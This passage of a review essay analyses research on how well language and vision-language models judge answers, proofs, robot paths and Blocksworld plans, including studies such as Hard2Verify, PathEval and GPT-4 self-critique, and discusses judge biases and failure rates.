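- On medium ones (d between 0.4 and 0.5), the correlation was above 0.9. Even here the line was not steep. Qwen3-32B, which solved about 80%, had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a model that solved about 50% had one of about 70%.
- On the easiest ones (d above 0.9), Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points.

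The result for easy problems shows that judging takes skills beyond solving, such as noticing a subtle error in someone else's reasoning. The result for hard problems is encouraging for weak judges, because a model that solved only 40% of the problems reached a balanced accuracy of 70%, well above chance. On the hardest reasoning questions, however, solving ability made almost no difference, and judges did worse than chance.

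### How the errors come about

The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so Zhou and colleagues could look for the causes of wrong verdicts. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the candidate's. When their own answer was wrong, they rejected a correct candidate because it disagreed with theirs. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake.

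A simple model makes the consequences clearer. Suppose a judge solves each problem by itself, gets the right answer with probability s, and accepts a candidate only if the two answers match. Let m be the probability that, when the judge and the candidate are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Then

true positive rate = s,

true negative rate = 1 − (1 − s)m,

balanced accuracy = ½[1 + s − (1 − s)m].

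As problems get harder, s falls and the judge rejects more correct answers. The true negative rate can stay high, because two wrong answers to an open question rarely match. With m close to zero, a judge that could solve none of the problems would reject almost everything and have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Multiple-choice questions can push balanced accuracy below 50%. With three options, two are wrong, so m, the chance that two wrong answers match, is 1/2 if wrong choices are evenly spread. A judge that always chose a wrong option would reject every correct candidate and half of the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason judges did worse than chance on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

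But this model cannot easily explain why Qwen2.5-72B caught only 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors, because (1 − s)m would have to be 0.83. The judge would have to fail at least 83% of the problems and, when it failed, repeat the candidate's mistake at least 83% of the time. More probably, it often followed the candidate's reasoning instead of working independently. GPT-4 did the same in the maths test by Zheng and colleagues.

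Strong generators produce wrong answers that are easy to follow. In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, a strong generator would make a mistake early on, such as overlooking one of several cases, and then reason consistently from it. A weak generator was more likely to contradict itself. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 incorrect answers for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These faults were rarer in answers from stronger generators. GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some faults, since it was itself acting as a judge, but its task was narrower than deciding whether a whole solution was right.

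### Judging proofs step by step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about judging and solving in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake.

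Each of the three models then judged its own solutions. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was almost always higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers took this as a sign that judging is easier than solving, so judges may not need to be as capable as the generators they check.

This comparison is easy to pass, because a judge that accepted every step would be right as often as the steps were written correctly. A judge does better than that whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. For example, if 58% of steps are correct, as they were overall in this test, a judge that accepts 95% of them and catches 30% of the wrong ones gets 68% of its verdicts right. By this measure it judges better than it solves, although it misses most errors.

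A correct step is also much easier to produce than a correct solution. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

That low number allows a better test of the question, because Claude Sonnet 4 also judged all 200 solutions. For whole solutions, Pandit and colleagues report the average and the harmonic mean of two rates, how often it accepted correct solutions and how often it rejected flawed ones. These were 78.2% and 73.4%, which only rates of about 98% and 59% fit. Since Claude tended to accept too much, it must have accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and rejected about 59% of the flawed ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had nearly the same scores. So a model that could solve very few of these problems could still tell many good solutions from bad ones.

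Some of this success may have come from easy cases. At least 68 of the flawed solutions were Claude's own, and all three models caught Claude's errors more easily than the other two models' errors. A judge could also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. When the judges had to name the first wrong step, Claude's balanced accuracy was only 53%, and GPT-5, the best judge, reached 71%.

The weaker judges failed as Zhou and colleagues would predict. GPT-4.1's scores on single steps imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for just one input. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, while a human expert pointed out that two polynomials can be equal at one point without being identical. The gap is easy to miss because the step reads well and is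 partly true.

So the two sets of results conflict less than they first seem to. Most of these competition problems ask for a proof, so the judge has to check the steps and can't just work out a final answer and compare. Checking whether one step follows from the last can be much easier than finding the proof. But weak judges let most wrong steps through, and on both tests errors from strong generators were the hardest to catch. Judges that were better at solving hard maths problems also tended to rank higher on Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues suggest may mean that a judge needs some minimum ability to solve problems.

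### Newer models

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, are much better judges. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting and DeepSeek-R1 reached 73.1%, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 judged individual steps with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%.

How well a judge does still depends on which model generated the answers. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on. Unlike the other judges, these caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones, but they too caught fewer errors from strong generators than from weak ones. o3-mini's score on JudgeBench comes from judging the answers of GPT-4o, an older model that is weaker at this kind of problem.

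Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a similar dependence in more recent models. They took good answers to difficult questions and had a model insert an error, for example by shortening a database command so that it deletes all users instead of only inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve each faulty answer, once without feedback and once with feedback that explained how to fix the error. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it.

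The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of revisions by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One revision in each pair was made with feedback and one without, and only the one made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, and still did so 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. The errors Gemini could not fix alone were probably also subtler in general, so the drop does not prove that being unable to fix an error causes a model to misjudge it.

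Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger judge, did worse when the generator was closer to its own level. It preferred the fixed answer in 81% of such pairs from Qwen3-8B but in only 55% of those from Gemini 3 Flash. Ties were allowed, so guessing would give about 33%. On errors from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. These are less reliable, because the model that decided which revisions had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators on these errors (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the inserted errors).

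When an inserted error was the only difference between two answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original 97 to 99% of the time, depending on the type of error. The revisions also differed in many other ways, including style and formatting, and the judge often gave these differences more weight than the error. At least part of the failure therefore came from what the judge paid attention to, rather than from an inability to recognise the error.

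Weak judges can also default to a particular fault label instead of acceptance. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 judges on conversations about machine learning papers, biomedicine and company finances, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b last. The judges also had to name the type of fault. The strongest judges almost never overused the label "evasion", but those at the bottom of the ranking used it up to 42 percentage points too often.

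## Can a model tell which of two paths is better?

Vision-language models from 2024 mostly did no better than guessing at telling from pictures which of two paths was better. Most of them did much better when they also received the paths' measurements as text, so their main difficulty was seeing the paths. Newer models see better, but they still lose track of lines and overlook obstacles.

The most detailed evidence is PathEval, the test by Aghzal and colleagues that includes the truck example.

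### How PathEval works

Each PathEval question has the same form as the truck example, with the two paths shown side by side. The 1,150 environments are of four kinds: mazes with circular walls, mazes with straight walls, wavy horizontal barriers, and randomly placed obstacles. Every question comes in a 2D and a 3D version.

RRT-Connect, a standard path-planning algorithm, generated the paths. It grows branching trees of collision-free moves towards randomly chosen locations until they connect the start and the goal, so each run can give a different path. The researchers ran it 30 times in each environment and threw out the paths that did not reach the goal.

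They then calculated seven *path descriptors*, which are numbers computed from a path's geometry. For a path through the points p₁ to pₙ, let cⱼ be the distance from pⱼ to the nearest obstacle, D(p, q) the distance between points p and q, and θⱼ the angle by which the path turns at pⱼ₋₁.

| Path descriptor | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimum clearance | the smallest cⱼ |
| Maximum clearance | the largest cⱼ |
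| Average clearance | (1/n) Σ cⱼ |
| Path length | Σ D(pⱼ₋₁, pⱼ), for j from 2 to n |
| Smoothness | Σ θⱼ, for j from 3 to n |
| Number of sharp turns | how many θⱼ exceed 90° |
| Maximum angle | the largest θⱼ |

The name "smoothness" is misleading, because it measures the path's total turning, so a higher value means that the path bends more. A straight path has a smoothness of 0, and one with three right-angle turns has a smoothness of 270.

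To find pairs of clearly different paths, the researchers rescaled each descriptor so that its lowest value in an environment became 0 and its highest became 1. They then treated each path as a point in seven dimensions and chose the five pairs that were farthest apart, using no path twice.

Each of the 15 scenarios has its own list of descriptors that should be high or low. In the table below, "turning" covers total turning, the number of sharp turns and the maximum angle.

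| Scenario | Clearance | Length | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck; articulated bus; crane | – | – | Low |
| Firefighting robot | High (average, minimum) | Long | – |
| Vehicle hiding in a war zone | Low (average, maximum) | Short | – |
| Delivery drone | High (average, minimum) | Short | Low |
| Aid robot after an earthquake | High (minimum) | Short | – |
| Museum robot | High (minimum) | – | Low (maximum angle ignored) |
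| Combine harvester | High (average, minimum) | – | – |
| Forklift | High (minimum) | – | Low |
| Taxi; vehicle guiding a visually impaired person | High (average, minimum) | – | Low |
| Mars rover | – | Short | Low (maximum angle ignored) |
| Soil-monitoring robot | Low (average, maximum) | Long | – |
| Inspection robot in a nuclear plant | Low (average, maximum) | Long | Low |

Some of these lists are debatable. The crane is described as having trouble with narrow passages, but clearance does not count in that scenario, so a judge could be marked wrong for sensibly choosing the roomier path.

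A pair of paths qualified for a scenario only if the two differed clearly in at least one of that scenario's descriptors. The thresholds for a clear difference were 0.8 grid units for the clearances, 50 grid units for length, 90° for total turning, 1 for the number of sharp turns and 30° for the maximum angle. The test set has 70 pairs for each scenario, 1,050 in total, and another 13,500 pairs are for training.

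The truck pair shows how this works:

| Descriptor | Path 1 | Path 2 | Difference | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sharp turns | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum angle | 124.35° | 93.12° | 31.23° | 30° |
| Total turning | 843.07° | 809.65° | 33.42° | 90° |

The pair qualifies because of the first two descriptors, and all three favour Path 2. The same pair would not qualify for the firefighting robot, because the paths differ by only 0.50 in minimum clearance, 0.56 in average clearance and 0.29 in length. The wrong answer printed for that robot therefore probably appears only in the illustration and not in the test set.

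The truck pair is easy to label because its descriptors agree, but descriptors can conflict. The aid robot, for example, needs a short path that stays away from the walls, and a shortcut may run close to a wall. Aghzal and colleagues give no rule for such cases. They say that knowing one of the relevant descriptors is enough to answer correctly, but this could be true for every pair only if the relevant descriptors never conflicted. The labels seem to follow some consistent rule, because a model trained on the descriptor values reproduced 96% of them, but it is less clear whether people would agree with that rule.

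### Knowing what matters, seeing it and combining it

Aghzal and colleagues tested nine models with the pictures alone, with the pictures and the descriptor values, and with the values alone. These are the results for 2D pictures.

| Model | Pictures | Pictures and values | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 50.9% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
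| InternVL2 40B | 50.6% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 50.5% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 50.1% | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| InternVL2 8B | 48.9% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 48.0% | 69.5% | 68.6% |

With 1,050 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%, so only GPT-4o was clearly better than guessing when the models judged from the pictures. Llama may have been too. It gave no usable answer for 198 pairs, and if its score counts those as wrong, it was right on about 59% of the pairs it did answer.

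The researchers divide the task into three abilities: knowing which properties matter in a scenario, seeing how the two paths compare on them, and combining those comparisons to choose a path.

Their direct test of the first ability is weak. They gave eight of the models the list of descriptors and asked which ones were important in each scenario. A model passed if it named at least one relevant descriptor, and the models passed 92 to 100% of the time. But most scenarios have three or more relevant descriptors out of seven, so a model that named three at random would pass about 90% of the time.

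The gain from the descriptor values is better evidence that a judge can know the criterion and still be unable to see which candidate meets it. Most models improved by 11 to 23 percentage points when they had the values alongside the 2D pictures, and a model has to know which values matter to use them. GPT-4o did at least as well with the values alone as with both. Some of the gain may come from the wording, since the list of descriptors hints at what to look for. Still, a model that chooses correctly 89% of the time from numbers and 66.5% of the time from pictures clearly has trouble getting the numbers out of the pictures.

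GPT-4o's answer in the truck example fits this explanation, because it used the right criterion but misjudged which path had fewer sharp turns.

GPT-4o had problems besides seeing the paths. It did especially badly on the firefighting robot, which should cover as much of the building as possible, because the model tended to choose the shorter path. A longer path does not always cover more ground, since it may double back on itself. Aghzal and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had learned to prefer short paths because people usually ask for the shortest one. With the combine harvester, GPT-4o did no better when it had the descriptor values. In that scenario, the judge is told that the driver has difficulty seeing obstacles but must infer that the path should stay away from them.

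Some of the smaller models failed to combine the information. LLaVA-NeXT 7B was given the total turning of two routes for a long bus, 98.6° for Path 1 and 480.6° for Path 2. It chose Path 2, and its explanation wrongly gave that path the lower value. InternVL2 8B also chose Path 2, but because it gave weight to clearances that do not count in that scenario.

### Choosing by position

Judges that could not tell the two paths apart often chose based on their position. Path 1 was the right answer for 530 of the 1,050 pairs, but GPT-4o-mini chose Path 2 for 1,016 of them, and LLaVA-NeXT 7B chose Path 1 for 1,028. When the researchers swapped the two paths, LLaVA-NeXT 7B still chose Path 1 for 1,041 pairs, and its explanations described turns the paths did not have.

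The researchers also replaced the names "Path 1" and "Path 2" with random ones, such as "Path Xu2q". This made LLaVA-NeXT 7B split its choices more evenly, 580 to 470, but its accuracy stayed close to chance.

GPT-4o chose Path 2 for 772 pairs in the original order and 792 after the swap. Its accuracy was 66.5%, but the figures for the original order imply that it was right about 90% of the time when Path 2 was better and only about 43% of the time when Path 1 was better. Position bias also affects judges of text, as a later section describes.

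### What GPT-4o could see

To find out which properties GPT-4o could detect, the researchers asked it which path had the lower value of each descriptor. They used the test pairs, then new sets of 50 pairs with larger differences. The table shows the results for 2D pictures, with the new set that had the largest differences.

| Descriptor | Average difference, test pairs | Accuracy | Average difference, widest pairs | Accuracy |
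|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum clearance | 0.59 | 46% | 3.7 | 86% |
| Maximum clearance | 0.12 | 44% | 3.8 | 50% |
| Average clearance | 1.31 | 53% | 5.8 | 73% |
| Path length | 19.7 | 58% | 113.4 | 94% |
| Total turning | 141° | 74% | 448° | 90% |
| Number of sharp turns | 0.58 | 76% | 4.3 | 60% |
| Maximum angle | 32° | 71% | 99° | 94% |

On the test pairs, GPT-4o could often tell which path turned more, but it did only about as well as chance on all three clearances, partly because the differences were so small. The maximum clearances of two paths differed by only 0.12 grid units on average, which people would probably miss too.

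Larger differences between the two paths improved accuracy on most descriptors. Accuracy on maximum clearance stayed at chance, perhaps because the judge has to find the single most open spot on each path. Accuracy on the number of sharp turns fell, and Aghzal and colleagues suggest that more turns are harder to count. With only 50 pairs, each of these figures could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

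GPT-4o had trouble comparing distances even in simple pictures. The researchers drew one rectangular obstacle and asked GPT-4o which of two points, lines or curves was closer to it. The two distances differed by about 14 grid units on average, far more than in the mazes. In 2D, GPT-4o was right 77% of the time with points, 64% with straight lines and 59% with curves.

People judging by eye do the full task much better than GPT-4o, at least in 2D. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged 30 pairs in 2D and 30 in 3D. They scored 73 to 90% in 2D and 60 to 76% in 3D, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 47% on the same pairs. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the 2D pictures contain enough information for a good judge to choose correctly.

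### Is the vision encoder to blame?

In a vision-language model, a *vision encoder* turns each image into vectors (lists of numbers), which a language model processes along with the text. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the bottleneck. Some of their evidence is good, but one of their experiments could not have shown this.

They first fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT 7B (trained it further) on the 13,500 training pairs. After 50 passes through the data, it was right only 52% of the time from pictures, and 51% when training could also change the vision encoder. When the training and test questions included the descriptor values, it reached 96%. So the model could learn the rule for choosing a path, but not how to apply it to pictures.

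The researchers also tested whether the model could memorise answers. After 100 passes through just 50 training examples, it got only 72% of them right. When they added random text to each example, it got all of them right. The text carried no information about the paths but made the examples easy to tell apart. The model apparently had trouble telling them apart by their pictures alone, which suggests a problem in the vision encoder or its connection with the language model.

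The weaker experiment used a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the encoder's output. The researchers encoded two images separately, joined the vectors end to end, and trained a single linear layer to tell whether the images were the same. With six encoders, the probe was right 49.5 to 54.0% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that the encoders could not distinguish between paths.

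But a linear layer cannot do this task in general, even with a perfect encoder. Let u and v be the vectors for two different images. The layer computes a score

s(u, v) = a·u + b·v + c,

where a and b are vectors of learned weights and c is a learned number. A positive score means "same" and a negative score means "different". For any choice of a, b and c,

s(u, u) + s(v, v) = s(u, v) + s(v, u),

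because both sides equal a·u + a·v + b·u + b·v + 2c. To be right about all four pairs, the layer would need two positive scores on the left and two negative scores on the right, which is impossible. It can get at most three of the four right.

In practice it should do even worse. If the identical and the different pairs use the same images, both kinds get the same score on average. With the usual cross-entropy training loss, the best such layer then gives every pair the same score, whatever the images, and is right 50% of the time. A probe that received the difference between the two vectors, and could respond to its size, would have been a fairer test.

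When the researchers trained the encoders along with the probe, accuracy rose to between 72 and 78%. This is puzzling, because the same argument applies to any encoder that processes the two images separately. Perhaps the identical and different pairs differed in some other way, or the encoders had memorised some of the pairs. In either case, the improvement only weakly supports their conclusion that path judges need specially trained vision encoders.

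They also report that the vectors for different paths were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Some similarity is expected because the pictures share a drawing style and often the same walls. A small difference between two vectors can still contain the information a judge needs.

### Choosing among robot motions

Models do better when the differences between paths are easier to see. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) had models choose the robot motion that best matched an instruction such as "move the can while staying away from the lamp". The researchers used path-planning algorithms to generate 50 paths for each problem in simulated homes, then grouped similar paths and kept one from each group, so the remaining candidates were quite distinct. They then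 wrote a description of each candidate that fitted none of the others.

A robot moved through a room in 126 problems and moved its arm over a table in 432. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an open model from 2025, chose the right path in 71.4% of the room problems and 65.5% of the arm problems. GPT-4o did worse on the room problems. The margin over guessing depends on the number of candidate paths, which was only two in several of the printed examples.

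In the room problems, Qwen was right 74.4% of the time when the instruction was about distance from an object and 63.9% when it was about the shape of the path, such as straight or zigzag. In PathEval, by contrast, GPT-4o was better at seeing turning than clearance. This may be because passing on the far side of a table from a window is a much larger difference than leaving a slightly wider gap between a path and a wall.

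Wu and colleagues also compared ways of showing the candidates. Drawing all the paths in one image, as dotted lines in different colours, worked best. Showing each path in its own image and asking for a score out of 100 was less accurate, although it used more queries. The researchers suggest that a model shown only one path at a time scores inconsistently from one request to the next. A grid of screenshots of the moving robot did only slightly better than random selection, probably because each screenshot was so small. In general, accuracy rose with image size, roughly in line with the number of tokens the model could use for the image.

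One common failure was not recognising which path was the shortest or longest, though a program can calculate this easily. Sometimes a model also chose a path that did not exist, such as a red one when no path was red.

Fine-tuning helped more here than on PathEval. After training on only 98 examples, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL reached 75%, but this figure is rough because the test had just 28 problems.

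### Newer models

There seem to be no published PathEval results for models newer than those of 2024, but three studies from 2026 test closely related abilities.

A judge has to follow a path before it can count the turns. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, using a single spiral line with eight coloured dots on it. The model had to list the dots in order from one end to the other, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The researchers varied how tightly the line was wound but kept its length the same.

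| | Loose spiral | Tight spiral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

A typical mistake was to jump from one loop of the spiral to the next one out. The models made similar mistakes when following one of several wires that never crossed. GPT-5.4 traced only 51.8% of the wires correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the six models, traced 76.7%. A judge that jumps between parts of a path in this way would miscount the path's turns.

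Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised its accuracy on the tight spiral by 55.5 percentage points, to about 76%. It used nearly seven times as many reasoning tokens on the tight spiral as on the loose one, and it often tried to reconstruct the spiral's geometry instead of following the line. Most of the other models gained much less from reasoning. Giving the models instructions on how to trace a line helped little, even though they could write good instructions themselves.

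Hong and colleagues also found signs of weakness in the vision encoder, using a better probe than PathEval's. They trained a linear probe to predict the colour of the next dot on a line from the encoder's output for the part of the image around the current dot. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the probe was right 57.0% of the time when the line was alone, 48.4% with one other line nearby and 36.6% with two. The model's tracing accuracy in the same three conditions was 100%, 98% and 28%. Nearby lines therefore weaken the information in the encoder's output, but the probe misses some of what the model uses, since with one other line nearby the model traced almost perfectly while the probe was wrong about half the time.

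*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is closer to PathEval because it involves choosing between two paths. It used 862 pairs of possible trajectories for a car. GPT-4 proposed which trajectory in each pair was better, and people checked its choices. GPT-5 agreed with the preferred choice 55.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 55.5%, only slightly better than guessing. A trained model that identified which driving rules applied, and used programs for the measuring, reached 82.8%.

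That result is less impressive because a simple rule does well on these pairs. The pairs come from *DriveCritic* (2025), and one trajectory in each was driven by a human. People preferred the human trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78%. On the 862 pairs that Sun and colleagues kept, the rule of choosing the trajectory closest to the human driver's was right 70.5% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 did worse than this rule, although they did not have the human trajectory to compare with.

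The most recent of these studies, *EgoPathBench* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026), includes GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026. The study gave models a picture of a room from a robot's point of view, with numbered points marked on it. The models had to pick out the points that a robot 0.6 metres wide could occupy and plan routes between points. A checker with a 3D model of the room supplied the ground truth.

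GPT-6 Astra judged single points about as well as people. On a small set of shared questions, its balanced accuracy for the 0.6-metre robot was 85.6%, compared with 82.6% for people. Planning was much harder. On the full test, only 10.0% of its routes for that robot both avoided collisions and ended in the right place.

The researchers then asked GPT-6 Astra, in separate queries, whether each step in 50 of its plans was possible. It accepted 308 of the 318 possible steps but rejected only 21 of the 59 impossible ones. Its accuracy was 87%, but its balanced accuracy was 66%. Four people judged 40 short stretches of route from the same kind of picture. They accepted 91% of the possible stretches and rejected 84% of the impossible ones.

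This comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-6 Astra. It had proposed the impossible steps itself, so they were probably the kind it finds hardest to recognise. Even so, it sometimes caught its own planning mistakes when judging. It labelled every step correctly in 23 of the 50 plans, and eight of those 23 contained an impossible step that it now rejected.

Zhao and colleagues also provide evidence that the vision encoder is not always the cause of errors. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model, on 31,852 examples without changing its vision encoder. Its balanced accuracy at judging single points for the 0.6-metre robot rose from 54.9% to 83.4%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's 75.1% on the full test. The encoder must already have captured much of the necessary information, which the rest of the model learned to use.

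## Can a language model check a plan step by step?

A language model can check short symbolic plans fairly reliably if it writes out each action's preconditions and resulting state. Models that skip this work often accept plans that fail. A symbolic plan either works or fails, and a program can determine which. Checking one doesn't require interpreting a picture or weighing a short route against a safe one.

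### Blocksworld and VAL

Most of the experiments use Blocksworld, the planning-competition version of the blocks world, in which a robot hand has four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; X is no longer clear or on the table |
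| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear and on the table; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty; Y is no longer clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear; X is no longer clear or on Y |

The usual checker is VAL, a plan validator from 2004 that reads problems written in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning. It simulates the plan symbolically and checks the preconditions and the final goal (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026).

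In an invented example, block A is on block B, block C is on the table, and the goal is to have C on B. Someone proposes this plan:

| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |
| 1. Unstack A from B | A on B: true. A clear: true. Hand empty: true. | Hand holds A; B and C on the table; B and C clear |
| 2. Stack A on C | Hand holds A: true. C clear: true. | A on C; B and C on the table; A and B clear; hand empty |
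| 3. Pick up C | C on the table: true. Hand empty: true. C clear: **false**. | None, because the plan has failed |
| 4. Stack C on B | Not reached | – |

The plan would work if step 2 put A on the table instead. A judge could easily miss the mistake. C was clear at the start, so a judge that checked step 3 against the starting state would accept that step. A judge that checked only the last action could also accept the plan, because that action puts C on B, which is the goal.

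### GPT-4 as a judge of its own plans

GPT-4 planned poorly in tests by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. Given one worked example, it solved 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It solved only 4% when the researchers replaced the names of actions and conditions with misleading words. In this version, called Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", a clear block is a "province", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The rules are the same, so the change makes no difference to an ordinary planning program.

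*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 produces better plans when it judges them itself. GPT-4 wrote a plan for each of 100 Blocksworld problems, and the researchers prompted it separately to judge whether the plan was valid. If it judged the plan invalid, they passed its explanation back and prompted it for a new plan, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems at the first attempt, 55% when it judged its own plans and 88% when the plan validator VAL judged them instead.

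The researchers attribute the gap to GPT-4's *false positive rate*, the share of invalid plans that the judge accepts. Of the 100 final plans, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 had accepted 38 of those, a rate of 84%. But this sample is skewed. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so the rate omits the invalid plans that GPT-4 rejected in earlier rounds. With an average of 3.48 rounds per problem, GPT-4 must have judged about 348 plans and rejected about 256 of them. If nearly all of those were invalid, its real false positive rate was closer to 13%. Even so, 38 of the 92 plans it accepted were invalid, which is far too many to rely on its approval.

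*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the judge separately from the loop. GPT-4 judged five plans of different kinds for each of 100 problems.

| Kind of plan | Right verdicts, ordinary names | Right verdicts, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Contains an impossible action | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
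| Possible, but misses the goal | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Random actions | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-4's own, correct | 53 of 55 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4's own, invalid | 28 of 45 | 97 of 97 |

The paper gives a false positive rate of 18.6% with ordinary names, although the breakdown above adds up to 49 of 345 invalid plans, or 14%. GPT-4 also rejected 15.5% of the correct plans. The reported rates give a balanced accuracy of about 83%, so GPT-4 was much better at judging Blocksworld plans than at writing them. It was worse at catching its own mistakes, and accepted 17 of the 45 invalid plans it had written.

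GPT-4 often rejected flawed plans for the wrong reason. It rejected 70 of the 100 plans that contained an impossible action, but correctly named the first such action and its failed preconditions for only 8. In one printed exchange, it rejected a plan because it claimed the blue block was on the yellow one, when the plan had just put the blue block on the red one. The plan actually failed two actions later. After two revisions, GPT-4 accepted a plan that achieved only one of the three goals.

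When the names were disguised, GPT-4 rejected almost every plan. It accepted only 0.5% of the incorrect plans, but it also rejected 97% of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy was 51%. Judging its own plans in a loop reduced its success from 4% to zero. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct solutions, and the same kind of loop reduced its success from 16% to 2%.

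Stechly and colleagues argue that language models do something closer to approximate retrieval from their training data than to computation. So they think the usual reason for expecting judging to be easier, that checking a plan takes less computation than finding one, doesn't apply to these models. The collapse in performance with disguised names fits this view well, but the results with ordinary names fit it less well, unless GPT-4 had seen more judgements of block-stacking plans than plans themselves.

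They concluded that language models should propose plans and external checkers should decide whether to accept them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes this arrangement, which they call "LLM-Modulo". The explanations seemed to matter less than the checker. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times until VAL accepted a plan, without giving it any feedback, it solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems.

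### The reply from Google DeepMind

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, showed that a model can gain a great deal from judging its own plans. Their prompt gives the judge the rules in PDDL. As in the trace above, the judge must look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state, without skipping any action. Its verdict must be "the plan is correct", "the plan is wrong" or "goal not reached".

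The planner's prompt included 16 solved examples and, after each rejection, its failed plans and the judge's comments. There were up to ten rounds of criticism. The table compares this with the same loop using VAL. The last column is the share of VAL's improvement that the model achieved by judging its own plans. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver parcels, and in Mini-Grid, a robot finds its way through rooms with keys.

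| Problems | No judging | Model judges itself | VAL judges | Share of VAL's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023, Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 88% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Same, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Same, disguised names | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Same, Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Same, harder Logistics | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
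| Same, Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Same, harder Mini-Grid | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Judging each plan five times and taking the majority verdict helped further. On problems with three to five blocks, Gemini reached 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL. With disguised names, it reached 37.8%, slightly more than with VAL, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

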